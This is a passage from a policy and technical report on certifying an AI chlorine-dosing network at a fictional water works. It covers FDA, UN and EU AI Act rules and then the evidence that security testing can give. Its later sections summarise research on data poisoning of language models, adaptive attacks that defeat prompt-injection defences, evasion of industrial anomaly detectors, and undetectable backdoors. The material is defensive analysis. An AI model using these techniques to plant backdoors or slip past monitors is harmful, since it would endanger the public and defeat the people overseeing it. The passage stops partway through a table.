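The car also records events such as the system switching on or asking the driver to take over. Investigators must be able to identify which software was installed at each event. A water works could apply the same rule to its dosing log, so that it could identify which version of the network proposed a bad dose.

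Regulation 157 contains no separate procedure for retrained models. An updated lane-keeping network goes through the same test as any other software, and whether the old results still apply is just as open to dispute. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which also relies heavily on auditing how the maker manages safety.

### Fixed changes or a certified process

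The FDA decides in advance which changes a device maker may introduce and what results those changes must achieve. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to changes planned in advance. Authorities applying UN vehicle rules mostly assess whether a carmaker is competent to manage changes, then let the carmaker judge which changes to bring to them. The approaches differ in emphasis, since the FDA also expects a sound quality system and the vehicle authorities also test vehicles.

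The table applies both approaches to the dosing network.

| Event at the water works | With an FDA-style plan | With UN-style rules |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining on records from the same sensors | The supplier installs the new version if it passes the agreed tests | The supplier decides whether the original test results still hold, and applies for approval if they do not |
| A turbidity sensor from another manufacturer | Allowed if the plan includes such sensors and the new one meets its specification | The supplier makes the same judgement and records it |
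| False records in the training data | The supplier can retrain if the plan covers it and the protocol still works | The supplier must respond in a reasonable time and report to the authority |
| The network also starts to control coagulant | New application | New or extended approval |

For routine retraining, the FDA's approach gives the public more protection. A regulator can see the pass mark before anyone has a commercial reason to lower it, and an auditor can later check whether the supplier met it. Under the UN approach, much depends on how the supplier judges its own product at a time when it probably wants to release the update.

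The UN approach handles unforeseen attacks better because a carmaker with a good process can respond to an attack that nobody listed, as long as the fix leaves the approval intact. The carmaker's security duties also continue between updates, whereas a change control plan applies only when the manufacturer changes the device. In the United States, section 524B partly makes up for this limitation for connected medical devices.

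Both approaches could save work across many water systems. One audit of a supplier's security and retraining process would be relevant to every works the supplier serves. Change control plans could also share most of their text, but each plan's pass marks would have to suit the local water, and each new version of the AI system would need testing on local data.

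## European Union law: security duties for AI in infrastructure

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers AI in many sectors, including water supply, which the aircraft, device and vehicle rules do not cover. It requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to deal with data poisoning, evasion and other attacks named in the Act. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. In infrastructure, the provider normally assesses its own system, and its duties begin in December 2027.

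### When infrastructure AI is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk. Point 2 covers systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarified what a safety component is. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or automation does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the failure test can include systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

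In draft guidelines, the European Commission has proposed a narrower reading of "high-risk" for AI in infrastructure. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system is high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and its operator is a "critical entity", an organisation that a national government has designated under a separate directive on resilience. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at a small one. Operators do not have to tell suppliers that they have been designated, but they can require high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents.

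The table shows examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page based on the draft.

| System | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component in the supply of water |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | The same |
| Control of traffic lights according to traffic | Yes | It limits possible harm to road users |
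| Prediction of maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecast of grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link to harm, although a malfunction could disturb the supply |

The European Commission treats anomaly detection in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not when it only gives an operator more information to consider. The distinction is so fine that two competent assessors could easily disagree about how to classify the same detector.

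The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

#### Why cybersecurity tools fall outside

A recital in the AI Act's explanatory introduction excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission gives the example of software that monitors traffic on a grid operator's communication networks and alerts staff to possible intrusions. This software works independently of the equipment that controls the grid, so its failure does not directly cause physical harm.

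That reasoning is sound for accidents but weaker for attacks. An intruder who can evade the detector may reach the control equipment unnoticed, yet the detector's provider has no duty under the Act's security article to test for evasion. The exclusion probably would not cover a detector that could also disconnect a pump controller by itself, because a false alarm might then stop a physical process, and the provider could hardly claim that the detector was only a cybersecurity tool.

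#### Classifying the dosing network

The network at the invented water works appears to qualify because its failure would be dangerous, even if its supplier describes its purpose as saving chemicals. Too little chlorine can make people ill, and the limiter stops only overdoses. This conclusion assumes that the government has designated the works as a critical entity.

The supplier could reasonably argue that the network is not a safety component, because the same recital describes safety components as parts that infrastructure does not need in order to function, and a works that disinfects with chlorine needs some way to set the dose. However, the Commission includes AI that controls traffic lights, which are also part of the normal running of a junction. It would be safer to treat the network as high-risk until the guidelines are final or a court has ruled.

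The result could change if an independent chlorine monitor automatically switched the plant to conventional dosing. A failure of the network would then be much less dangerous, and the supplier could compare the network with the gas pipeline tool. The changed result would reward a good safeguard, but it would also release the supplier from the Act's duty to guard against poisoned data, and the plant would depend heavily on the monitor.

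### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The Act sets no numerical levels.

The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. A waterworks could compare the accuracy of each quarterly version of the network with the stated figure.

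**Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider can use redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. Conventional dosing that takes over when the network stops would count as redundancy.

If a system continues to learn in service, its provider must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The dosing network is frozen between updates, so it is debatable whether this duty applies, but quarterly retraining can cause the same problem. Suppose the water needs 2.0 mg of chlorine per litre and the first version proposes 10% too little, or 1.8 mg. If the supplier trains the second version to reproduce the recorded doses, and it makes the same 10% error, it will propose 1.62 mg. If the pattern continues, the fourth version will propose 1.31 mg.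 The supplier can avoid this by training on independently measured demand instead of past doses.

**Cybersecurity.** Article 15(5), as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must include measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of attack or weakness.

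| Attack or weakness | Example at the water works |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds false readings to the quarterly training records |
| Model poisoning | The supplier starts from a ready-made model that contains a backdoor |
| Evasion | Someone chooses sensor inputs that make the network propose too small a dose |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone sends many queries and reconstructs the parameters |
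| Model flaws | The network makes a wild forecast for a rare combination of flow and temperature, and an attacker learns of it |

This list is much more specific than the aviation rule on aircraft networks or the component requirements in IEC 62443, but it sets no strength of attack that the system must withstand. The words "where appropriate" also mean that the provider first judges which measures are needed. Because the list refers to third parties, there is some doubt about whether it covers a supplier's employee who uses legitimate access to plant a backdoor. A careful provider would include that case, because the duty to address poisoning applies regardless of who did it.

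### Who checks compliance

The provider itself carries out the conformity assessment for every system that is high-risk only because of Annex III, point 2. Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system at national level. In ISO/IEC terminology, this is a declaration rather than a certification.

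The European Union confirms in the amending law that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems whose assessment can involve a notified body. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The Commission has the power to extend outside assessment to AI systems in infrastructure.

The main exception to self-assessment is AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws, such as those for lifts and medical devices. Providers of these systems follow the procedure in the product law, which may require a notified body. A hospital could therefore have an independently assessed diagnostic system while its water plant uses AI dosing software that only the software's supplier has assessed. The available figures do not show how many infrastructure systems follow each route. Providers generally assess software like the dosing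 system themselves, and the Act requires no conformity assessment for tools outside the high-risk category.

National market surveillance authorities can later inspect the provider's documents, order corrections and impose fines. They supervise AI systems in infrastructure even when one company builds both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. In other sectors, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems built this way.

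Self-assessment is cheaper and avoids a queue like the one for cryptographic modules. It also suits a field with few agreed tests for independent assessors to run. But a provider that misunderstands evasion will probably overlook it when both designing and assessing the system, and an authority may not discover the mistake until after an incident.

### Retraining and "substantial modification"

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in service that affects its compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment do not count.

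Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The 2026 amendments left both provisions unchanged.

The dosing network does not learn in service, so the exception does not clearly apply to it. The definition itself leads to much the same result, because a quarterly update is not an unforeseen change if the supplier planned it in its initial assessment. The documentation would need content similar to that of an FDA change control plan. Extending the network to also control coagulant would change its purpose and require a new assessment.

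Unlike an FDA plan, this documentation does not need a regulator's acceptance before the provider relies on it. The provider of an infrastructure system can write it, judge whether it is adequate and decide whether each update falls within it. A provider that allowed itself generous margins might have to defend them only if an authority asked.

If the supplier followed the documented procedure for planned retraining but unknowingly used poisoned records, the system would also not need a new assessment. The retrained system could still breach Article 15, because the article's duties apply throughout the system's life. In practice, the supplier would have to detect the problem with its own tests.

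If the works itself retrained the network and the change was substantial, the works would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. European Union law now specifies that the original provider must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

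### The draft standard prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing a standard, *prEN 18282*, that would make the requirements of Article 15(5) more precise. It covers only risks specific to AI and leaves conventional IT security to other standards. It applies to high-risk systems, but providers of other systems can use it too.

The provider first describes the system's surroundings and the assets it must protect. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, selects measures and tests them. The draft has separate clauses on data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Each sets out measures for the five tasks in Article 15(5): prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Another clause covers generative AI.

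The chapter on testing could be especially useful for certification. It covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests and red-team exercises, in which specialists act as attackers. It also has clauses on what the attacker is assumed to know, which events in the system's life call for testing, and acceptance criteria. EASA's guidance and the US agencies' advice leave these last three points mostly open.

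CEN-CENELEC says the standard provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But the standard lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, as long as the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences against evasion are still immature, but it means that two providers could follow the standard and provide very different protection.

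On 7 May 2026, the draft went to the national standards bodies for comment, more than eight months after that stage was due. In mid-2026 it was listed as not harmonised, with a publication date of 12 January 2027. Until the Commission cites a published version in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets no legal presumption that its system complies with Article 15.

### Reusing other security assessments

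Under Article 42(2), a system certified under a Cybersecurity Act scheme, such as EUCC, is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The presumption applies only to the requirements the certificate covers, and only if the Official Journal has published a reference to the scheme. A certificate for the dosing network's access controls and update mechanism would therefore help show that those parts comply, but it would not cover data poisoning if the laboratory never examined it.

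The Cyber Resilience Act applies more generally, setting security requirements, including secure design and vulnerability handling, for hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. A supplier of dosing software would probably have to comply whether or not the network was high-risk.

The European Union has now made the link between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act explicit by adding Article 42(3) to the AI Act. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. One condition is that the product's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. A supplier can therefore use one set of documents for both laws, but must still address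 poisoning and evasion even if its passwords and patches are in order. Meeting these conditions satisfies only the cybersecurity requirements, so the duties on accuracy, robustness and feedback loops still apply.

### The revised timetable

The European Union published the amending law on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. Article 113 now gives these dates for the high-risk duties:

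| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in, or as, products under the EU laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal commentary published in November, stresses that the new dates are fixed, whether or not standards are ready. If prEN 18282 appears on schedule, providers of infrastructure systems will have less than eleven months to apply it.

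A further exemption covers older systems. If a provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must in any case comply by 2 August 2030. A municipal water works may count as a public authority, depending on its legal form.

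It is unclear how this applies to retraining. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, but whether a modification is substantial depends on what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, and an exempt system never had one. A supplier that installed its first dosing network in November 2027 could argue that new parameters leave the design unchanged. If the authorities agreed, the supplier could send the works retrained versions for years without having to address the attacks in Article 15.

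### General rules and the complaint of duplication

The European Union defends the general approach by pointing to risks that arise from AI itself, such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. Existing product law may cover pressure, voltage or radio interference thoroughly but not address poisoned training data. A supplier that sells similar forecasting software to water and gas companies can also work from one list of attacks. Sectors without their own AI rules get a minimum set of duties without waiting for their regulators to write rules, a process that has already taken several years in aviation.

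The complaint is that companies must prove similar things several times, since a manufacturer may have to satisfy the AI Act, the law covering its product and the Cyber Resilience Act, each with its own documents and authority. General wording adds to the work because a provider must find out what "appropriate" security means for its kind of equipment.

Lawmakers partly accepted the complaint in 2026. The amending law largely moves AI in machinery out of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028. For AI in some other products, the Commission can limit duties that sector law already covers equally well, as long as overall protection does not fall. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The European Union also wants standards that cover both the AI Act and product laws. Aviation keeps its own procedures, but its rule-makers must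 take the AI Act's requirements into account.

These changes help infrastructure suppliers much less. The power to limit overlapping duties applies to AI in regulated products but not to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, so the dosing network's supplier would benefit mainly from the link to the Cyber Resilience Act. It would also have less reason than a machine builder to complain about overlap. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the software's general security, and Article 15 adds a duty to address attacks on its data and model. The supplier may have to record some of the same facts in two files, but without Article 15 it might not have to examine the training records for tampering.

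## What tests can show about a model's security

Article 15 of the AI Act requires suppliers to address poisoning and evasion, but it does not specify how strong an attack a system must withstand. An examiner therefore has to decide what evidence to demand. Some of it can come from running the model, but the rest has to come from how the supplier trains the model and from the plant where it is used.

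### 3,000 runs without a failure

In the simplest test, an examiner draws cases at random from realistic records and counts the model's failures. Suppose the dosing network proposes an acceptable dose in all 3,000 runs. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when p is 0.1%. The examiner can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, n independent runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, so showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million such runs.

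Even without an attacker, this result is weaker than it looks. A network that proposes a dose every five minutes makes 3,000 proposals in just over ten days, but these are far from 3,000 independent cases because a river changes little in five minutes. A failure rate of 0.1% would still allow about 105 bad doses a year. Retraining can also introduce new errors, so the count restarts with each quarterly version.

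The bound also fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. If a backdoor responds to one input in a billion, the 3,000 random runs have about three chances in a million of triggering it. Random testing is still a reasonable requirement because it gives a defensible figure for ordinary accuracy, but it provides almost no evidence about evasion or backdoors.

### A guaranteed radius

For evasion, an examiner can ask for a mathematical guarantee that small changes to the input will not change the answer. Randomized smoothing provides one for a model of any size. It works as follows:

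1. Take the current sensor readings and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on many noisy copies of the readings.
3. Use the answer that the model gives most often.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority answer stays the same for every change to the readings smaller than a radius R:

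R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

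The formula applies to models that choose between categories, so suppose the dosing network sorts incoming water into bands of chlorine demand. (If it outputs an exact dose instead, a related result limits how fast the smoothed output can change.) Suppose also that the supplier scales each input so that one unit equals one standard deviation of that sensor's ordinary readings, which is 5 turbidity units for the turbidity sensor. A radius of 0.64 then covers a turbidity reading that is off by up to 3.2 turbidity units, provided every other reading is correct.

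A radius that is large for one reading may be small for a sustained attack that changes many, because it limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker alters four sensors equally, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.32 standard deviations in each. If the network reads the last hour of turbidity as 12 separate values and the attacker shifts them all equally, the limit is about 0.18 standard deviations each, or less than one turbidity unit.

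If the intruder runs a hose of clean water past the sensors and turbidity drops from 20 units to 2, that reading alone changes by 3.6 standard deviations, more than five times the radius. The supplier could enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but covering this change with the same probabilities would require a σ of about 2.8. The noise would then be almost three times the ordinary variation in the readings, and the network could hardly distinguish one kind of water from another.

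Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their smoothed classifier gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5, and for 12% at a radius of 3.0. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 67% to 44%. Other researchers have since improved on these results, but an examiner who knows only the two probabilities cannot guarantee a larger radius than the formula gives.

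The shape of the guaranteed region may not suit a waterworks either, because standard smoothing treats every input alike, whereas an intruder may completely control one sensor and none of the others. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that protect some inputs more than others, as well as negative results about the method's limits.

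An examiner should also check that the plant runs the smoothed version in service and not just in the test, because the guarantee applies only to the majority vote. The examiner should check too whether the network is wrong about certain kinds of water, because smoothing guarantees only that the answer stays the same and can certify a wrong answer.

#### Exact checks for smaller models

Some models can be checked exactly without added noise. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) applied such a check to network intrusion detectors built from ensembles of decision trees. A solver searched every combination of changes within a fixed limit to see whether any would hide a known attack. At the tighter of two limits, one ensemble was certain to detect at least 99.8% of the attacks and another all of them. At the looser limit, the figures were 98.8% and 99.3%. A neural network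 in the same study detected only 7.1% to 31.5% of attacks that a search program had disguised, depending on the random seed used in training.

Tree ensembles are common in industry, so an examiner could reasonably ask why a supplier chose a neural network if a model that allows exact checking would do the job. But as the study's title indicates, resisting disguised versions of known attacks is different from recognising new ones.

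Guarantees for sensor data are still rare. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reviewed work on learned detectors of false readings and found only one guarantee. That guarantee limited how far the readings could shift in time and did not take physical laws into account.

### Attackers who know the defence

Where no guarantee is available, the examiner can hire people to attack the model, but the result depends heavily on how hard they try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for large language models. Some were meant to stop users from getting forbidden content, and others to stop hidden instructions in a document from taking control of the model. Most of the original evaluations reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

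The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and used ample computing power. They ran three kinds of automated search and an online competition with more than 500 participants. Attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences rely on carefully worded instructions to the model. A fixed set of known attacks had succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

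Language models are unlikely to control a chlorine pump, but the same problem appeared earlier in image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues point out that defences for these classifiers repeatedly failed when researchers attacked them with variants of simple, known methods.

A certification condition that names a fixed list of attacks would be easy to write and easy to satisfy. Suppliers would tune their models to the list, and attackers would use other methods. In a better test, the testers would know how the defence works and have to spend a minimum amount of effort attacking it, and the report would record both conditions. A successful attack would prove that a weakness exists, but even under these conditions, a failed one would only show that these testers did not find a weakness with the time and access they had.

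### Poisoned training records

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether a few false records would have no effect among millions of genuine ones. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones received proportionally more training text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

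The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share during fine-tuning.

This undermines any condition that limits unverified data to a percentage. For the largest model in the study, even a limit of 0.1% would have allowed more than 600 times as much poisoned text as the attack needed.

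The backdoor in the study made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and more complex behaviours may need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns such a model into a commercial assistant, and they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor. The figure of 250 examples also does not carry over to a small forecasting network.

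#### Contamination at a water testbed

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to a water works in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They used data from SWaT, a water treatment testbed built to study attacks. They trained 11 kinds of detector to recognise normal operation, then trained them again after adding recordings of attacks to the "normal" data. The added records equalled 1% to 10% of the clean set. In other trials, they added random noise to genuine records.

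The table shows five of the detectors. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms.

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Attacks missed with clean data | Largest loss of F1 after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads sequences (LSTM-AE) | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Comparison with similar past readings (LOF) | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
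| Linear summary of the readings (PCA) | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Boundary around normal readings (SVM) | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| Random decision trees (isolation forest) | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

The neural network had the best score on clean data, but adding 1% of attack records cut its score from 0.88 to 0.44. The isolation forest's score did not fall, though it had missed 42% of the attacks to begin with. An examiner who compared only the clean scores would have chosen one of the detectors that are easiest to poison. Random noise did little harm, so a supplier that tested only for noisy data could get a misleadingly good result.

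The intruder with the hose could contaminate 1% of the records. At one record every five minutes, a quarter produces about 26,500 records, and 1% of them is 22 hours' worth, so two hours a week would be enough. However, the dosing network is not an anomaly detector, so it could be more or less sensitive to false records.

The experiment covers one testbed, and Ozbek and colleagues did not look for the worst possible poison. They also kept the data used to set alarm thresholds clean, but an intruder at a real plant might poison that data too. The results may therefore be optimistic.

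An examiner may find the design of the experiment more useful than the scores. A supplier can add false records to a copy of its training data, retrain, and measure how much worse the network performs. Because this tests the training method, the result should remain relevant for later versions that use the same method and kind of data.

### False readings in operation

Researchers have also attacked detectors of this kind after training. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Erba, Taormina and colleagues used data from WADI, a water distribution testbed. The detector learned how the readings normally relate to one another and raised an alarm when they departed from that pattern. The share of anomalous readings it caught fell from 68% to 12% when the researchers manipulated 4 of the 82 sensor channels.

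Simply replaying old, normal readings worked much less well. It set off more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the channels, because the replayed values no longer matched the genuine ones. Physical relationships between readings therefore provide some protection, but an attacker who learns them can overcome it.

Protecting only the most important sensor can leave an anomaly detector vulnerable. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) tested attacks that altered a few sensors but not the sensor of interest. On three sensor networks, these attacks reduced the F1 scores of two advanced detectors by 36% to 50% on average. At a water works, protecting the turbidity sensor would not be enough if the network also relied on conductivity readings that an attacker could falsify.

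Erba and colleagues note that authenticating all sensor signals would eventually prevent their attack at the process level, though it would impair normal operation. An assessor can test authentication by sending forged messages, but authentication would not stop the attack with the hose.

### Backdoors that an examiner cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test will find, whereas a more thorough test might have found the weaknesses in the attacks described so far. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own data, but a dishonest supplier could still sell customers a way to get any application approved by changing a few of its digits.

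In their definition, the dishonest trainer produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a slight change to any input and reverse the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell this model from an honestly trained one without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results:

- **When the examiner can only query the model**, a dishonest trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to the output of any training procedure. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The model treats part of its input as a digital signature and changes its answer when the signature is valid. An examiner can no more guess such an input than forge a signature.
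- **When the examiner can see all the parameters and training data**, an undetectable backdoor is still possible for a particular training method called random Fourier features. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The trainer follows the method faithfully and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

The second result has more serious implications for certification, but it is narrower. The researchers proved a similar result for one simple type of neural network, and left open whether their method extends to networks trained in the usual way, through many rounds of small adjustments. Both results assume the trainer is dishonest, so they do not describe what an outsider could do by falsifying some of the data.

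The first construction also needs an input large enough to hold a digital signature. Four sensor readings, each with 1,000 possible values, carry only about 40 bits of information in total, whereas a signature usually needs hundreds. An hour of data from each sensor might be enough, but the attacker would then have to control the exact digits of dozens of readings. For a small dosing network, a crude backdoor that responds to a rare combination of flow and temperature is probably the more realistic threat.

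Training the delivered model for a few more rounds may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but standard training no longer changes it. Randomized smoothing can neutralise a backdoor that depends on small changes to the input, but a trainer who knows the amount of noise it adds can design a backdoor that needs larger changes.

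#### Backdoors planted only through data

The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is partly reassuring about attackers who can only influence the labels on training examples. Kaneko argues that if ordinary training can teach a model to recognise a backdoor's trigger, a defender can use the same training to learn what the trigger is. The defender needs full access to the model and at least as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. Experiments on four language models supported the argument, and none produced a backdoor that both worked for the attacker and was impossible to reconstruct.

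The condition about examples is hard to meet, because a waterworks would probably have no examples of the trigger until after an attack, and perhaps only a few then. The result also does not contradict the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their dishonest trainer uses the random numbers or the parameters instead of the labels.

Together, the two papers suggest that an examiner should look closely at who controls the training. A defender has a chance of recovering the trigger if an outsider corrupts some training records, but inspecting the finished file may reveal nothing if the supplier is dishonest or an intruder controls its training computers.

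### Controls that work without finding the flaw

Records of where the training data came from help the supplier clean up after someone discovers an attack, and restricting who can edit the data makes an attack harder to carry out. Neither measure would catch the hose readings, so the works also has to control physical access to the sample pipe.

**Signed and repeatable builds.** A signature on the model file does not protect against a dishonest supplier. To address this, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest methods that let a customer verify that the supplier trained the model both correctly and with random numbers it did not choose. They warn that proving this takes considerably more computing than honest training, and that the approach is much harder to use when the supplier also provides the expertise.

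A small network allows a simpler check. The works could choose the random seed and pay a second company to repeat the training from the same records and code. If the two model files match, the supplier's staff probably did not make a hidden change during training. The second company would still have to inspect the code, because a backdoor there would appear in both files. The supplier would also have to keep its software versions and settings fixed, because small rounding differences could otherwise make the files differ even if the training was honest.

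**Independent limiters.** A limiter restricts what an attacker can achieve by any method, including undiscovered ones. The limiter at the invented works sets no minimum dose, but adding one would not remove all the risk. If the water's chlorine requirement varies from 1.5 to 3.5 mg per litre over the year and the minimum is 1.5, an attacker could still cause a shortfall of 2.0 mg per litre on the worst day. A minimum of 3.5 would prevent this, but the plant would then use so much chlorine all year that the network would save nothing.

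An independent measurement of residual chlorine, with a switch to conventional control, can cover the remaining gap. It works against poisoning, evasion and backdoors because it checks the water instead of the model.

However, the measuring instrument needs regular maintenance. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in water systems, excluded SWaT's chemical analysers from its training data because their baselines had drifted by as much as 18 standard deviations between recordings. A poorly maintained chlorine sensor could trigger constant false alarms or fail to detect a real shortage.

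Physical laws offer another check. The water that enters a tank, minus the water that leaves it, must match the change in level. This check can reveal a false flow reading but not a false turbidity reading, because turbidity does not affect the balance. More generally, Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* that industrial intrusion detectors usually monitor one aspect of a system, such as the timing of messages. Operators therefore have to run several in parallel, which is a heavy burden for a small waterworks.

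### Evidence from the model, the process and the system

The table sorts the available evidence by what an examiner has to look at. "Process" means how the supplier collects data, trains the network and delivers it.

| What the examiner wants to know | Where to test it | Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the network err on ordinary water? | Model | Random tests on new, independent records | Repeat |
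| Can a small false reading change its answer? | Model | A guaranteed radius, or an exact check for some smaller models | Repeat |
| Can a skilled attacker mislead it? | Model | Adaptive attacks with stated knowledge and effort, which can reveal weaknesses but not rule them out | Repeat |
| How much harm do false training records do? | Process | Deliberate contamination of a copy of the data | Still relevant if the method and kind of data are the same |
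| Did someone plant a backdoor during training? | Process | Control of the training computers, and independent repetition of the training | Repeat for each version |
| Do the sensors measure the right water? | System | Inspection of the sample pipe, and comparison with separate instruments | Continues whether or not the network changes |
| What is the worst dose that can reach the pump? | System | Replacement of the network's output with extreme values | Still valid if the limiter and plant are the same |
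| Would anyone notice too little chlorine in time? | System | A trial of the independent measurement and the switch to conventional control | Still valid if the equipment and response are the same |

The model tests expire every quarter, and none can rule out a backdoor or a large false reading. The tests on the limiter and the chlorine measurement stay valid longer and cover attacks nobody has thought of, but they depend on the local plant. An examiner with a small budget should probably start with the limiter and chlorine tests, and use model tests mainly to decide whether the network is accurate enough to be worth installing.

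## Drafting reusable conditions for a learned component

Each regime described so far solves part of the problem of drafting conditions for the dosing network at the water works, but none offers a complete set. The table compares what they reuse, what someone checks at the installation, who decides, and what happens after a change.

| Regime | Reusable text | Check at the installation | Who decides | After a change |
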